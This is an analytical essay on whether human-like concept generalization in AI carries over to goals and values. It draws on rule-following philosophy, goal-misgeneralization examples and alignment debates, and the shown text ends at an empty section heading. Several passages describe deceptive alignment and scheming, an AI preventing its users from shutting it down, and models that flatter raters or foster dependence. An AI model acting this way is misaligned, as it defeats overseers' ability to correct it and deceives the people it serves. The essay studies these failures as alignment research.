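# Whether human-like generalization of concepts carries over to goals and values

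## The question: going on in the same way with words and with goals

A neural network trained on many thousands of labelled photographs can sort new photographs, often much as people would. Generalization is how a learner treats cases that were not among its training examples. Inputs that differ systematically from those examples are called out-of-distribution. Developers want AI systems to recognize unfamiliar things as people would. If a system also acts, they want it to keep pursuing the goals they intended when circumstances change. Researchers have a great deal of evidence about how systems recognize things, but they disagree about whether any of it is evidence about how systems pursue goals.

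Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 as far as 8, then add 5", so the examples alone don't determine whether the next number is 10 or 13. If two learners continue the series in the same way, something other than the series explains their agreement. The question is whether that would also lead them to extend their goals in the same way.

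### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the puzzle its best-known form in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument and the main replies. Take a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody has some such limit, since the numbers never end and lives do.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

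- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done has the same answer under both functions. For example, 20 quus 30 is 50, and 56 quus 56 is 112. So the sceptic says that if she means to go on using "plus" as she always has, she ought to answer 5.

Kripke grants that the suggestion is crazy, but he asks which fact about her makes it false, and that fact is surprisingly hard to find. A general instruction she learned, such as counting out two heaps and then counting the whole, doesn't settle the matter, because the instruction also consists of words, and "count" can be given a deviant reading as easily as "plus" can. Her disposition to answer with the sum doesn't settle it either, because the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers so long that she has no disposition to add them. Kripke also objects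 that a disposition concerns what she will say, while what she means by "plus" determines what she ought to say. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning implies an "ought" of that kind, but nearly all of them accept the weaker demand that whatever fixes a meaning must sort answers into correct and incorrect.

The puzzle isn't limited to arithmetic. A person's past use of "green" also fits "grue", which applies to things that are green before some date and blue after it. The puzzle also applies to goals because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, intentions and desires have conditions of fulfilment just as words have conditions of correct use. Someone who intends to see a play on Wednesday fulfils that intention by going, but not by staying home to grade exams. If nothing about a person fixes how she should apply "plus" in the next case, then nothing about her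 fixes what would count as getting what she wanted.

Goals add a second way to go wrong. Suppose a machine has so far done what its owners call keeping patients healthy. In a new hospital, it may apply "healthy" to unusual cases in a way its owners would not, which is the quus problem inside a goal. Or it may apply the word exactly as its owners do, but turn out to have been pursuing something else all along that used to coincide with health, such as low numbers on a chart. Agreement about the word "healthy" would rule out the first failure. The dispute is mostly about whether it would do anything to prevent the second.

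### Why people go on alike

Hannah Ginsborg's *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020) closely follows Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to write out series of numbers on command. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes the right numbers up to 1000 and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, he answers, "But I went on in the same way!" He seems to have understood the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Repeating the explanation is useless, since he will understand that in his own way too. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist.

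When someone points, people look in the same direction without working it out from a rule. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein accepts that a person's reasons for continuing a pattern soon run out, leaving only "This is simply what I do." People agree because they react alike and have had similar training. A walker can follow a sign-post only where there is a custom of using sign-posts, and people learn words like "same" and "uniform" from a teacher's examples, encouragement and correction.

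Readers differ over how much this explains. Kripke reads it as conceding the sceptic's point, since to call someone a rule-follower is then only to say that she gives the answers her community gives. John McDowell thinks instead that people inside a practice do know what its rules require, though nobody could work it out from outside. Ginsborg holds that a child can see 1002 as the fitting next step before she has grasped any rule, and that she comes to grasp the rule through such steps. But on all three accounts, the examples alone do not produce the agreement.

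Philip Pettit's *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* gives the most detailed account of what does produce it. He imagines creatures like us except that they do not yet follow rules, and asks how they might start. They begin with what he calls sensitization, in which a few instances make a creature responsive to an open range of others. For example, a pigeon that has found food behind triangular doors will peck at other triangular doors, whatever their colour. A simple robot could do the same. Pettit thinks neither is following a rule, because the class of triangles triggers the response but neither the pigeon nor the robot can attend to that class and try to get it right.

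Joint action requires attention to kinds. Creatures who hunt together have to think about kinds of animal as well as individual animals, and each has to suppose that the others have the same kind in mind. Pettit draws on Michael Tomasello's evidence that children between one and three commit themselves to shared goals and expect the same of their partners. Suppose the hunters call one kind "tigroo". They still have no rule for using the word, because nothing would count as a mistake. Each says it when inclined to, and if two of them disagree over an animal, each can shrug and walk away.

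Teaching makes mistakes possible. Teacher and learner assume there is a single pattern, a "pattern-for-us", which both can generally detect. If they disagree, then, one of them must have a poor view of the animal or something wrong with his eyes. The most obvious way to find out which is to ask others, and the odd one out corrects himself. This is how a colour-blind man learns to treat colours as real things that he sees badly. The shared pattern gives a person a target that he can aim at and miss, and following a rule amounts to aiming at it.

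Pettit's account improves on the bare observation that people agree, since it explains why they treat disagreement as a sign of error. It still requires a good deal of underlying agreement, because creatures with wildly different sensitivities would have no majority to consult. It also seems to suit concepts better than goals. People who disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo will assume that someone is mistaken, but if they disagree about whether to hunt it, they may simply want different things. Values fall in between, since people treat some disagreements about cruelty or fairness as signs of error and others as differences of taste.

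### Why neural networks make this an experimental matter

Wittgenstein's deviant pupil was a thought experiment, but a neural network is a real learner. It receives finite examples, has had no human childhood, and goes on in a definite way that researchers can record and compare with ours. How it goes on depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data. In people, shared natural reactions determine how we go on. A network's biases come from its architecture and training, and we can't infer from Wittgenstein or Pettit whether they resemble ours.

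Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tested the difference between plus and quus experimentally. They trained small language models on addition with numbers up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits and got 94% of sums right within that range. It got 0.1% right when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and none when they were three or four digits longer. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and got 76% right within that range but none just beyond it. The researchers then gave this model position markers that show which digits are in the same column but contain no procedure for carrying. Its accuracy rose to 92% within the training range, 73% just beyond it and 34% further out.

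The improvement came from changing the learner's leaning, which changed how it went on. The rule to be learned was the same, and the examples still stopped at 20 digits. Barman and colleagues also claim that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse on longer numbers, which seems too strong. Kripke's argument implies that the examples leave the continuation open, not that any learner will go wrong, so a model that added flawlessly at 40 digits would be no evidence against it. A model that breaks down at 21 digits is unlike the pupil, who calmly and competently does something else. These models are small, and their results don't show how the largest systems handle long sums.

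They also gave Qwen3-32B, a larger model, an explicit step-by-step rule for addition and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the steps were correct in only 24 of those 90. Correct answers were poor evidence that the model had followed the stated rule.

Some philosophers would object to the whole comparison. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues, in Wittgenstein's terms, that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct what one does. Barman and colleagues note, relatedly, that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is measured only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. Both observations may be right, but they matter less here than in a discussion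 of whether machines understand language. A system that acts in the world will continue its pattern of action one way or another, and people have reason to care which way, whether or not the system counts as following a rule.

### Concepts, goals and values

A concept is a learned way of grouping things, shown by how a learner classifies new cases or judges their similarity. A goal is what a system's behavior competently brings about across situations, as distinct from what the system can recognize or predict. A value is a standing preference or standard that guides choice among options, including new ones. These definitions depend only on behavior, so they apply to simple agents whose inner workings nobody has mapped. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which a system plans towards a goal if it consistently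 selects behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored set of outcomes.

Pettit's robot shows how these can come apart. Suppose that its keeper rewards it for pecking at triangular doors, and that every triangular door in training happens to be red, while the other doors are grey. Afterwards the robot meets a blue triangular door and a red square one. There are three things it might share with its keeper at this point:

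- *Grouping.* It may sort the doors by shape just as the keeper would, putting the blue triangle with the earlier triangles.
- *Recognition of what is good by the keeper's standards.* It may be able to predict, if somebody asks, that the keeper would want it to peck at the blue door.
- *Pursuit.* It may actually peck at the blue door.

A robot could share the grouping and the recognition and still go for the red square. Redness would then have been a proxy, a feature that coincided with the intended goal in training but not later. An agent in the video game CoinRun did something similar when it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

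This sort of failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system in new situations competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. In capability misgeneralization, the system acts incompetently, as the small models did with long sums. Ngo and colleagues explain why the difference matters by considering a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions will fix much of the system's incompetence, but if the scoring is skewed, they make things worse because the system plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

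In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction for the hardest cases, where people themselves are unsure how to extend their concepts. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to such a question, but people may still care a good deal that it be done their way. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to know how humans would extend their ethics. He worries mainly about whether the systems will be disposed to do it that way themselves. He suggests that where human ways of extending values are contingent, teaching them may be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

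### The carry-over inference

The disputed step from concepts to goals can now be put as an argument:

1. On new cases, the system groups things much as people do.
2. Its training examples fit endlessly many other groupings, so the agreement must come from inductive biases that resemble ours.
3. The system also acquires its goals and values from finite examples, and the same biases govern how it extends them.
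4. Therefore the system will extend its goals and values to new situations much as people would.

This is the carry-over inference. How far the grouping agrees has to be measured. A determined sceptic could reject the appeal to similar biases because any test of agreement is also finite, but he would then have to doubt for the same reason that people agree with one another. The inference depends mostly on the claim about goals, which makes two assumptions. The first is that the same biases shape both how a learner sorts things and what it wants. The second is that the training signal picks out the intended goal about as well as labels pick out the intended concept. The second assumption was false for the robot among the red doors, and a child with thoroughly human biases might also have learned to go for red there.

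*You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper, gives a reason to expect trouble here. Most current methods of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) work by shaping the training data. The paper argues that when the target is as complex as human values, many sets of data may lead a network to a simpler and dangerous alternative. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, are more hopeful about the general approach. They represent people's intentions as a collection of specific requirements and ask whether success on the requirements used in training extends to others. But they leave open when learning will generalize to requirements the system did not encounter in training, and the carry-over inference is in effect a proposal about when it will.

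People who accept or reject the inference often have different claims in mind. The strong form is that agreement on concepts is enough for agreement on goals and values. One clear case of shared concepts and divergent goals refutes it, and ordinary human life seems to supply many, since swindlers and their victims mostly agree about what money and trust are. The weak form is only that agreement on concepts raises the probability of agreement on values. No single case refutes this, so testing it means comparing many systems, or the same system trained in several ways, to see whether those with more human-like concepts also acquire more human-like values. A third form is that agreement on concepts is necessary for agreement on values. Someone can accept this while rejecting the strong form, and a system with quite alien concepts that still chose as we would in situations new to it would count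 against it.

The field is split between three positions. The first is that agreement on concepts carries over to values, because a learner that groups things as people do already has much of what it needs to value things as they do. Opponents reply that a system could share our concepts and still have different goals, since it can use the same accurate picture of the world to pursue almost any aim. The third position, which owes most to McDowell, is that only a learner that shares the human outlook can extend values to new cases, so a system without that outlook could not tell what counts as going on in the same way.

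## The case that human-like concepts lead to human-like goals

People who expect human-like concepts to lead to human-like goals usually begin with the order in which developers train a language model. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further to behave as an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. By the time developers reward the model for honesty, it has already processed many passages about honest and dishonest people, so fine-tuning can use a concept of honesty that the model already has.

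In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that if AI systems acquire concepts like helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early, those concepts are more likely to shape what the systems want. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives. Carlsmith grants that a system could fully understand the concepts without caring about them.

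Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with natural selection, which favored people who left many descendants but gave them a taste for sex and sweet food. Once people had contraception and ice cream, they could satisfy those tastes without leaving more descendants. Carlsmith replies that natural selection could not have made people want inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, passing on copies of one's genes, directly or through relatives), because until recently nobody had the concept. It had to work with things people could already detect, such as sweetness. A language model, by contrast, has a concept of honesty early in the training that shapes its motives.

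The contrast may be even sharper than he makes it. A person's genes are in place before she learns any concepts, so it would be hard for natural selection to attach a desire to one of them, however widespread it was. Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts the same network that holds the concept. Still, the lack of a concept of fitness can't fully explain human desires. Our ancestors presumably had some idea of children and grandchildren, which is fairly close to fitness, and natural selection still relied heavily on lust and a taste for sugar.

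Carlsmith calls motivations "human-like" if they are built out of human concepts, whatever they aim at. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have human-like motivations in this sense, provided it meant by "paperclip" what we mean. In November 2025, he thought that most AI misbehavior up to then had served recognizable aims, such as finishing a task or being helpful, and that none of the worrying cases clearly involved a really alien goal. That fits the argument from order of learning. But the argument doesn't show that an AI's goals will be good, because AIs learn the concepts of flattery and revenge from human writing along with the concept of honesty, and something else has to select honesty as the goal.

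### Why training might pick the intended concept

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, gives a reason to think that fine-tuning will build a model's goals from concepts it already has. Deceptive alignment occurs when a system with a goal other than the intended one behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Suppose developers want a model to follow directions within ethical limits. After pretraining it already represents directions and ethics, but Wheaton thinks it will have no long-term goals, because pretraining scores each predicted word separately and so never rewards a sacrifice now for a gain later. Fine-tuning then makes the small adjustments that most improve the model's score on the current batch of examples. Connecting its behavior to a concept it already has should be easier than building and maintaining a separate goal.

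The model's idea of ethics may be mistaken, but Wheaton says that if the model is acting on that idea, its mistakes will lower its reward and training will improve the idea. By contrast, a model that came to want paperclips before it learned what the developers wanted could use that knowledge to act as if it shared their goals. Further training would then teach it more about their wishes without changing its own. Wheaton therefore thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on whether understanding comes before goals, and that pretraining on human text makes this order very likely.

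But the correction he describes happens only if some training examples penalize the wrong goal. The robot among the red doors had no such examples, and a better concept of triangles wouldn't have changed that. Wheaton finds it hard to imagine a proxy that would fit all of a language model's varied training as well as the real goal does. The approval of whoever gives the rewards is an obvious candidate. It fits the examples at least as well as honesty does, and better where the raters are wrong. Wheaton explicitly excludes systems that pursue reward itself from his argument, so his 1% figure doesn't cover them.

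In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, and then did alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed, just as the same number series can be continued in different ways. This is good evidence that earlier learning affects which goal training selects. It also suggests that ordinary human writing leaves the choice fairly open, since otherwise some extra documents could hardly have changed it.

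OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. Training a model on "aligned" or "misaligned" documents affected its scores on tests that resembled those documents, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar. On realistic chat and agent tasks, the model scored about the same whichever kind of document it was trained on. These are early results, and other versions of the method may do better.

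*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining when developers train them further. Someone who thinks human-like concepts lead to human-like goals might welcome this, because good tendencies learned from human writing would last, but so would bad ones. A model that had only learned to imitate honest people in some contexts and swindlers in others might keep doing both.

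### Cats and instructions

Carlsmith has another argument, which asks less of the model's concepts. He thinks it quite plausible that AI motivations really will be alien in many ways, and he wants to know whether that would be fatal. He compares two tasks:

- Given a set of pictures, find all the ones that contain cats, and choose one.
- Given a set of options, find all the ones that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions, and choose one.

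His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A network trained on a limited but accurate set of pictures generalizes well, though imperfectly, to pictures unlike those it has seen.
2. It does so even though its way of classifying pictures is partly alien. For example, it makes mistakes on adversarial examples, images that somebody has altered to fool it, where a person would not.
3. Choosing options that fit an instruction is a task of much the same kind.
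4. So a model that chooses such options in training will probably go on choosing them in new situations, even if its motives are strange.

He is concerned about new situations where an AI could get away with something its users would forbid, such as preventing them from shutting it down. Developers want to train and test the AI where it has no such opportunity, so its good behavior has to extend from safe cases to dangerous ones.

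Carlsmith sets two conditions. The training data must be accurate, so that developers reward the model for following instructions only when it has followed them. And the model must not be scheming, which means behaving well in order to mislead people about what it will do later. Scheming isn't a concern with image classifiers, but Carlsmith worries a good deal about it in agents, and he treats preventing it as a separate problem that developers have to solve first.

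He also says that the comparison concerns choice. He assumes that a capable AI will know which options fit the instructions, and asks whether it will keep choosing them. But the two tasks differ in how closely knowing is tied to choosing. With pictures there is hardly any gap, because the network's classification is its answer, whereas an agent can classify an option correctly and then take a different one. By treating the tasks as alike, he moves from saying that the concept is available to saying that training selects it. This assumes that rewarding good choices ties the concept to choosing about as firmly as labelling pictures ties the concept to the label.

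That might be true. Classifiers face a similar problem, since a network that had seen cats only on sofas might learn to detect sofas. Varied enough pictures mostly prevent this, and Carlsmith can reply that varied instructions will do the same for an agent. But then his argument depends largely on variety, which his two conditions don't mention. The robot among the red doors met both conditions, because its keeper rewarded it only for pecking at triangular doors and it wasn't deceiving anybody.

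*Broadening the training set for alignment*, which also uses vision as a model for ethical judgment, points out that the label "out-of-distribution" is too crude, because results depend on how far outside the training examples an input lies and in what ways. A photograph of a cat in unusual light is only slightly outside them, while an AI's first real chance to escape its users' control may be far outside them.

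Carlsmith agrees that the size of the step matters. A real chance of gaining power may strengthen the incentive to seek it, and a wider range of possible actions may reveal that the AI's refusal to misbehave was shallow. He hopes to keep the step small by testing each system thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before exposing it to dangerous opportunities. He also wants far higher reliability than anyone asks of an image classifier. However, he thinks a slightly wrong concept does less harm when an AI uses it to rule out actions than when the AI tries to maximize it.

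As evidence that things may go well, he notes that fairly basic training has produced assistants that behave decently on many inputs that weren't in their training data. He complains that pessimists treat each bizarre episode as a sign that alignment is hard but don't treat the ordinary good behavior as a sign that it is easy. The complaint is fair, but it is less clear how reassuring the good behavior should be, because a model whose only goal was approval would usually have behaved just as well. Training systems on one set of options and testing them on quite different ones, as he proposes, would be more informative, provided the tests can distinguish the intended goal from its most likely proxies.

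### Whether values are easier to learn than skills

Beren Millidge goes further and argues that values should generalize better than skills. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) replies to the common fear that an AI's values won't keep up with its abilities as it improves. He started from a conjecture in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. The reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train the policy, the model that produces the answers.

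Millidge's most concrete evidence is how little developers need to add to a large language model to make a good reward model. A small network, or even a single linear layer, is often enough. If so little can turn the large model's internal states into judgments of good and bad answers, most of what those judgments require must already be there. Millidge thinks this is because people talk about their values all the time, so a model that learns to predict human writing picks them up with almost no extra learning. He adds that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof tends to be much easier than finding one, and most people can tell whether a situation would be good long before they know how to bring it about.

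All this makes a strong case that AI systems will be good judges of what people value. The case that they will want the same things is weaker, as his examples from human life show. Young children, he says, know what they want, even in new situations, well before they are any good at getting it. He is right, but the preferences they know are their own, and they extend them confidently to foods they have never seen. He also says that few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. But people judge by human standards, so this is little evidence of how reliably a machine would pursue standards that came from somebody else.

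Millidge also thinks uncertainty is easier to handle in values than in skills. A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad, usually with little harm, but caution alone isn't enough when it is unsure how to act. Assuming the worst helps only when the system is unsure, and an agent pursuing a proxy may be confident in it.

Good judgment would turn into good goals if developers used a reliable judge of human values as the scoring part of the planner that Ngo and colleagues describe. The agent would then pursue what it recognized as good, because they had built it to. Millidge calls it trivial to get such an agent to plan for a given value function. But developers mostly don't build language-model assistants this way. The reward model scores answers during training, and afterwards the policy acts without it. The policy may have acquired the reward model's standards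 or just habits that happened to earn high scores.

Millidge concedes much of this in his last paragraph. He says he doesn't completely understand how to instill values in agents that combine planning with learned habits, and he warns that a strong policy trained directly against a weaker reward model may exploit its errors. But he finds it increasingly unlikely that AI systems will fail to *understand* our values as they become more capable, and on that point his arguments are persuasive. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* rejects the larger claim, arguing that training's bias towards simplicity favors acting smart more than acting aligned.

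### Natural abstractions

So far the argument has assumed that AI systems will have concepts like ours. One reason to expect this is that they learn from our writing. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a language model copies the compressed picture of the world that people reason with, not the physical world. If so, its concepts could be human-like even where nothing in nature requires the boundaries we draw, which would be useful for concepts like fairness.

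In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth suggests that many concepts are natural abstractions, which summarize the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. For example, the exact positions of a tree's molecules make no predictable difference to somebody across a field, because noise in the air between them wipes that information out. A learner with limited capacity, whatever its design, should therefore discard the molecular detail and keep the concept of a tree. This would apply even to a learner that had never seen human text.

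Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem along these lines. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables. Call Alice's variable Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows Λ, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂.
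- *Redundancy.* Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). She could work out Λ from either observable alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. An observer can measure it in either of two widely separated portions of the gas, and once the observer knows the temperature, the details of one portion don't help predict the details of the other.

Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, but it can otherwise be anything. The theorem is that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, because everything X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable is something they share. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of recovering hers only if she could get it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

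This is an elegant reason to expect very different minds to share some concepts, but it may take very little to "have" a concept in the sense the proof uses. Bob counts as having Alice's concept even if his variable is just the raw data in X₁, as long as somebody could in principle compute her concept from it. Wentworth had made the same observation about forests. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all there is to know about its trees, but it doesn't pick them out. He is impressed that real networks do pick them out, often with a single neuron or a single direction in the network's activity. This is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover goals, because Alice and Bob make predictions and have no preferences.

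Natural abstractions also depend on what a learner is trying to find out. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) holds that an abstraction is good only relative to the questions it is used to answer. A frictionless plane is a fine abstraction for predicting where a rolling weight will end up, but useless for studying how surfaces wear. An AI that had to answer different questions from ours might do better with different concepts.

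Wentworth thinks human values are probably part of a natural abstraction, much as branching patterns are part of what there is to know about trees. Yudkowsky doubts this in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He would not be surprised if an AI shared our concept of an electron. He is less confident that it would share our concept of "easy to understand", because what counts as easy depends on the mind doing the understanding, and he thinks human values are full of concepts like that.

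Wentworth doesn't expect this claim, even if true, to settle what an AI will want. In *Alignment By Default* he gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He was much more pessimistic about the next step, giving only a 10–20% chance that, if they did, further training would produce a system that acted on that representation. He put the chance of both happening at about 10%.

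His reason is that any data about what people want are only a proxy for what they want. A system trained on human ratings does best by modelling the raters, including their mistakes. Wentworth hopes the ratings will be too noisy for the system to work out how they arise, so that it uses the model of human values it already has as the nearest approximation. The ratings would have to be noisy enough to hide the rating process while still pointing towards human values, and he says that no level of noise may do both. Developers might find one by trial and error, but if they keep whichever systems seem to behave well, they may also keep some that are only good at appearing to behave well.

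By 2024 Wentworth was treating shared concepts as close to a necessary condition for safety. He wrote that if natural abstraction failed, a 99% chance of doom would seem reasonable to him, and if it held, a range of technical approaches would be possible again. Yudkowsky answered that he had a separate and probably larger worry about whether machine learning could reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intended. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect ordinary training to do that either. He placed his hopes in other methods, such as finding the search process inside a trained network and redirecting it.

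## The case that shared concepts leave goals open

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how many of our concepts an AI would share, but both doubt that ordinary training would make it want what we want. That doubt would make sense even if the AI had every human concept, as a small invented example shows.

### Two agents and one coin

In a hypothetical video game, a character runs down a corridor. In every training level, a coin hangs on the far wall, so the character touches either both or neither. The game gives a reward of 1 for touching the coin and 0 otherwise. Two agents play it, each a planner of the kind Ngo and colleagues describe, with a predicting part and a scoring part. Training adjusts the scoring part to reduce the squared difference between its score and the reward.

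Both agents have the same predicting part, copied from a single network, and its concepts of "coin" and "far wall" fully match people's. It separates coins from buttons exactly where people do, and it can predict what people would say about a half-melted coin. Only the agents' scoring parts differ. Let C be 1 when the character touches a coin and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1 when it touches the far wall and 0 otherwise. One agent scores results by C and the other by W. C and W are equal throughout training, so the agents make the same moves and collect the same rewards. Both also predict the reward perfectly, so training has no error to correct in either agent.

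In a new level, the coin is in an alcove halfway along, the wall at the end is bare, and there is time to reach only one of them. The coin-seeker turns into the alcove and the wall-seeker runs past it. Yet both agents would have given identical answers if asked beforehand what was in the picture, which objects were alike, and even which of the two things people would want the character to reach. The same network produces both agents' answers, so no classification test, however long, can tell them apart.

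There are also many agents in between. Suppose the score is

λC + (1 − λ)W

for some number λ between 0 and 1. Every value of λ fits the training levels perfectly. In the new level, an agent with λ above ½ goes for the coin and one with λ below ½ goes for the wall, and nothing about how it sorts coins tells us which kind it is.

This example refutes the strong form of the carry-over inference, on which agreement about concepts guarantees agreement about goals. But because it stipulates that the goals differ, it doesn't show how often real training would produce a wall-seeker. A real learner doesn't choose λ at random, and the biases that lead it to group coins together may also make coins a more natural goal for it than walls, which is roughly the weak form of the inference.

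Endlessly many goals fit the training as well as the intended one does, but that alone doesn't make a network unlikely to learn the intended one. The same is true of ways of classifying photographs, and networks still classify new photographs well. Anyone who expects goals to diverge therefore has to explain why inductive bias should help less with goals than with concepts.

### What almost any training rewards

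In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, tries to explain this. He thinks developers never quite know what they are rewarding, because their labels contain mistakes, their programs have bugs, and their agents find strategies that nobody considered. He doesn't think the main danger is that an AI will be confused about what its trainers want.

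Mistakes in training do surprisingly little harm to a model's capabilities. If developers mean to train a model on weather records but load Spanish Wikipedia by accident, it will be worse at reciting the weather than they hoped, but it will still know more than it did before. Even a model that earns its reward by cheating gets some practice at solving problems. General ability improves a model's results under almost any training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), but the intended values improve them under very few. For example, people who rate answers may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. Bushnaq also imagines an AI with something like human empathy that spends part of its mathematics training wondering whether it should be doing mathematics at all, and so loses out to an AI with stranger goals that concentrates better.

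This is a stronger claim than the two agents support. In the corridor, the intended goal and the proxy fit the training equally well, whereas Bushnaq thinks the intended goal will usually fit worse. If a bug removes the coin from one training level but the game still gives a reward of 1 at the wall, the agent's score there is 1 − λ. The squared error is then λ², which is smallest when λ is 0. Every value of λ fits the other levels equally well, so training that minimizes the total error sets λ to 0 and produces a wall-seeker.

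Bushnaq's opponents can use the same calculation to reply. If the developers add levels in which the coin and the wall are apart and only the coin is rewarded, the squared error on those levels is (1 − λ)² at the coin and again at the wall, which is smallest when λ is 1. If such levels greatly outnumber the faulty ones, λ will end up close to 1. So the developers can tolerate some flaws in the training data, but they need to find the cases where the goal and its proxies lead to different behavior and reward the right thing in most of them.

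That is easy with coins but may be very hard with sincerity and agreeableness, because raters who prefer an agreeable answer often take it for a sincere one, and more ratings from the same people will repeat the mistake. Bushnaq similarly says that trainers might not recognize properly aligned behavior even in familiar situations. His example of the empathetic AI is less convincing. It assumes that caring about people lowers an AI's performance in training, and that training is thorough enough to remove whatever lowers performance even a little. Conscientious people can do calculus without constantly asking whether they should be helping somebody instead. The effect on an AI's performance might be tiny or large, and Bushnaq doesn't measure it.

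One reader of an early version of the argument suggested that a model that needed fewer examples would help, since developers could check each one more carefully. Ideally, the model would tie its behavior to the concept of human values it already had. The reader suspected that current models instead learn many special cases.

### Mistakes that correct themselves

Bushnaq's other main argument is about what happens after the trainers stop watching. Suppose a model has learned to calculate logarithms, but a quirk in its training data has also taught it to make the first digit a 2. Later it needs a logarithm to model a suspension bridge in a storm. The result conflicts with its other calculations, or the program that depends on it fails. The model finds the mistake and ignores the habit next time, without a trainer having to notice anything.

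Now suppose that developers tried to make a model nice, but their data also rewarded flattering the raters. The model ends up wanting to do things that seem nice, and also wanting to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice the second desire, but Bushnaq sees no reason to expect the model to remove it, because the model can only judge that desire by its other desires. A wrong concept of the logarithm can lead to a mistake in building a bridge, but there is no comparable mistake to show the model that a desire is wrong. The model might decide that it dislikes flattery. It might equally decide that it dislikes being nice, or blend the two into a new trait that nobody had in mind.

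The same is true of the wall-seeker. If it misjudges a jump and falls into a pit, it has a reason to jump further next time. But running past the coin doesn't conflict with its goal of reaching the wall, and thinking harder about the coin won't change that.

One reply is that a model might want to have whatever values its trainers intended. If it then found that it enjoyed making people dependent, it would see this as an error, like a wrong digit, and would have a motive to fix it. Bushnaq considers this reply and answers that the developers would first have to instill that desire, cleanly enough for it to dominate the others. He is right, but I think the reply still makes some progress.

 

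If a model wanted what its developers want, that one desire could lead it to correct its other values, so the developers would not have to get every value right. But this desire can itself turn out slightly wrong. A model that learned to want its developers' approval instead would correct many of its other faults but not that one.

*Value generalisation value correction* describes an artificial agent that recognizes that its reward function is probably incorrect and acts to correct it. At least some artificial agents can therefore correct their own goals. But an agent can judge its reward function incorrect only by comparing it with another standard, which somebody has to supply.

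Bushnaq finds the same asymmetry in people. Adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers but now spoils mathematics exams, so people learn to calm themselves down. Hardly anybody tries to close the gap between sexual desire and reproduction. Yet people revise some of their values when others object. Somebody who learns that his jokes hurt a friend may come to find them less funny. Pettit's hunters, who treat disagreement as a sign of error, have an early form of this habit. The habit works because people already care what others think, and Bushnaq says developers would have to put that kind of desire into an AI deliberately.

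### When the world model changes

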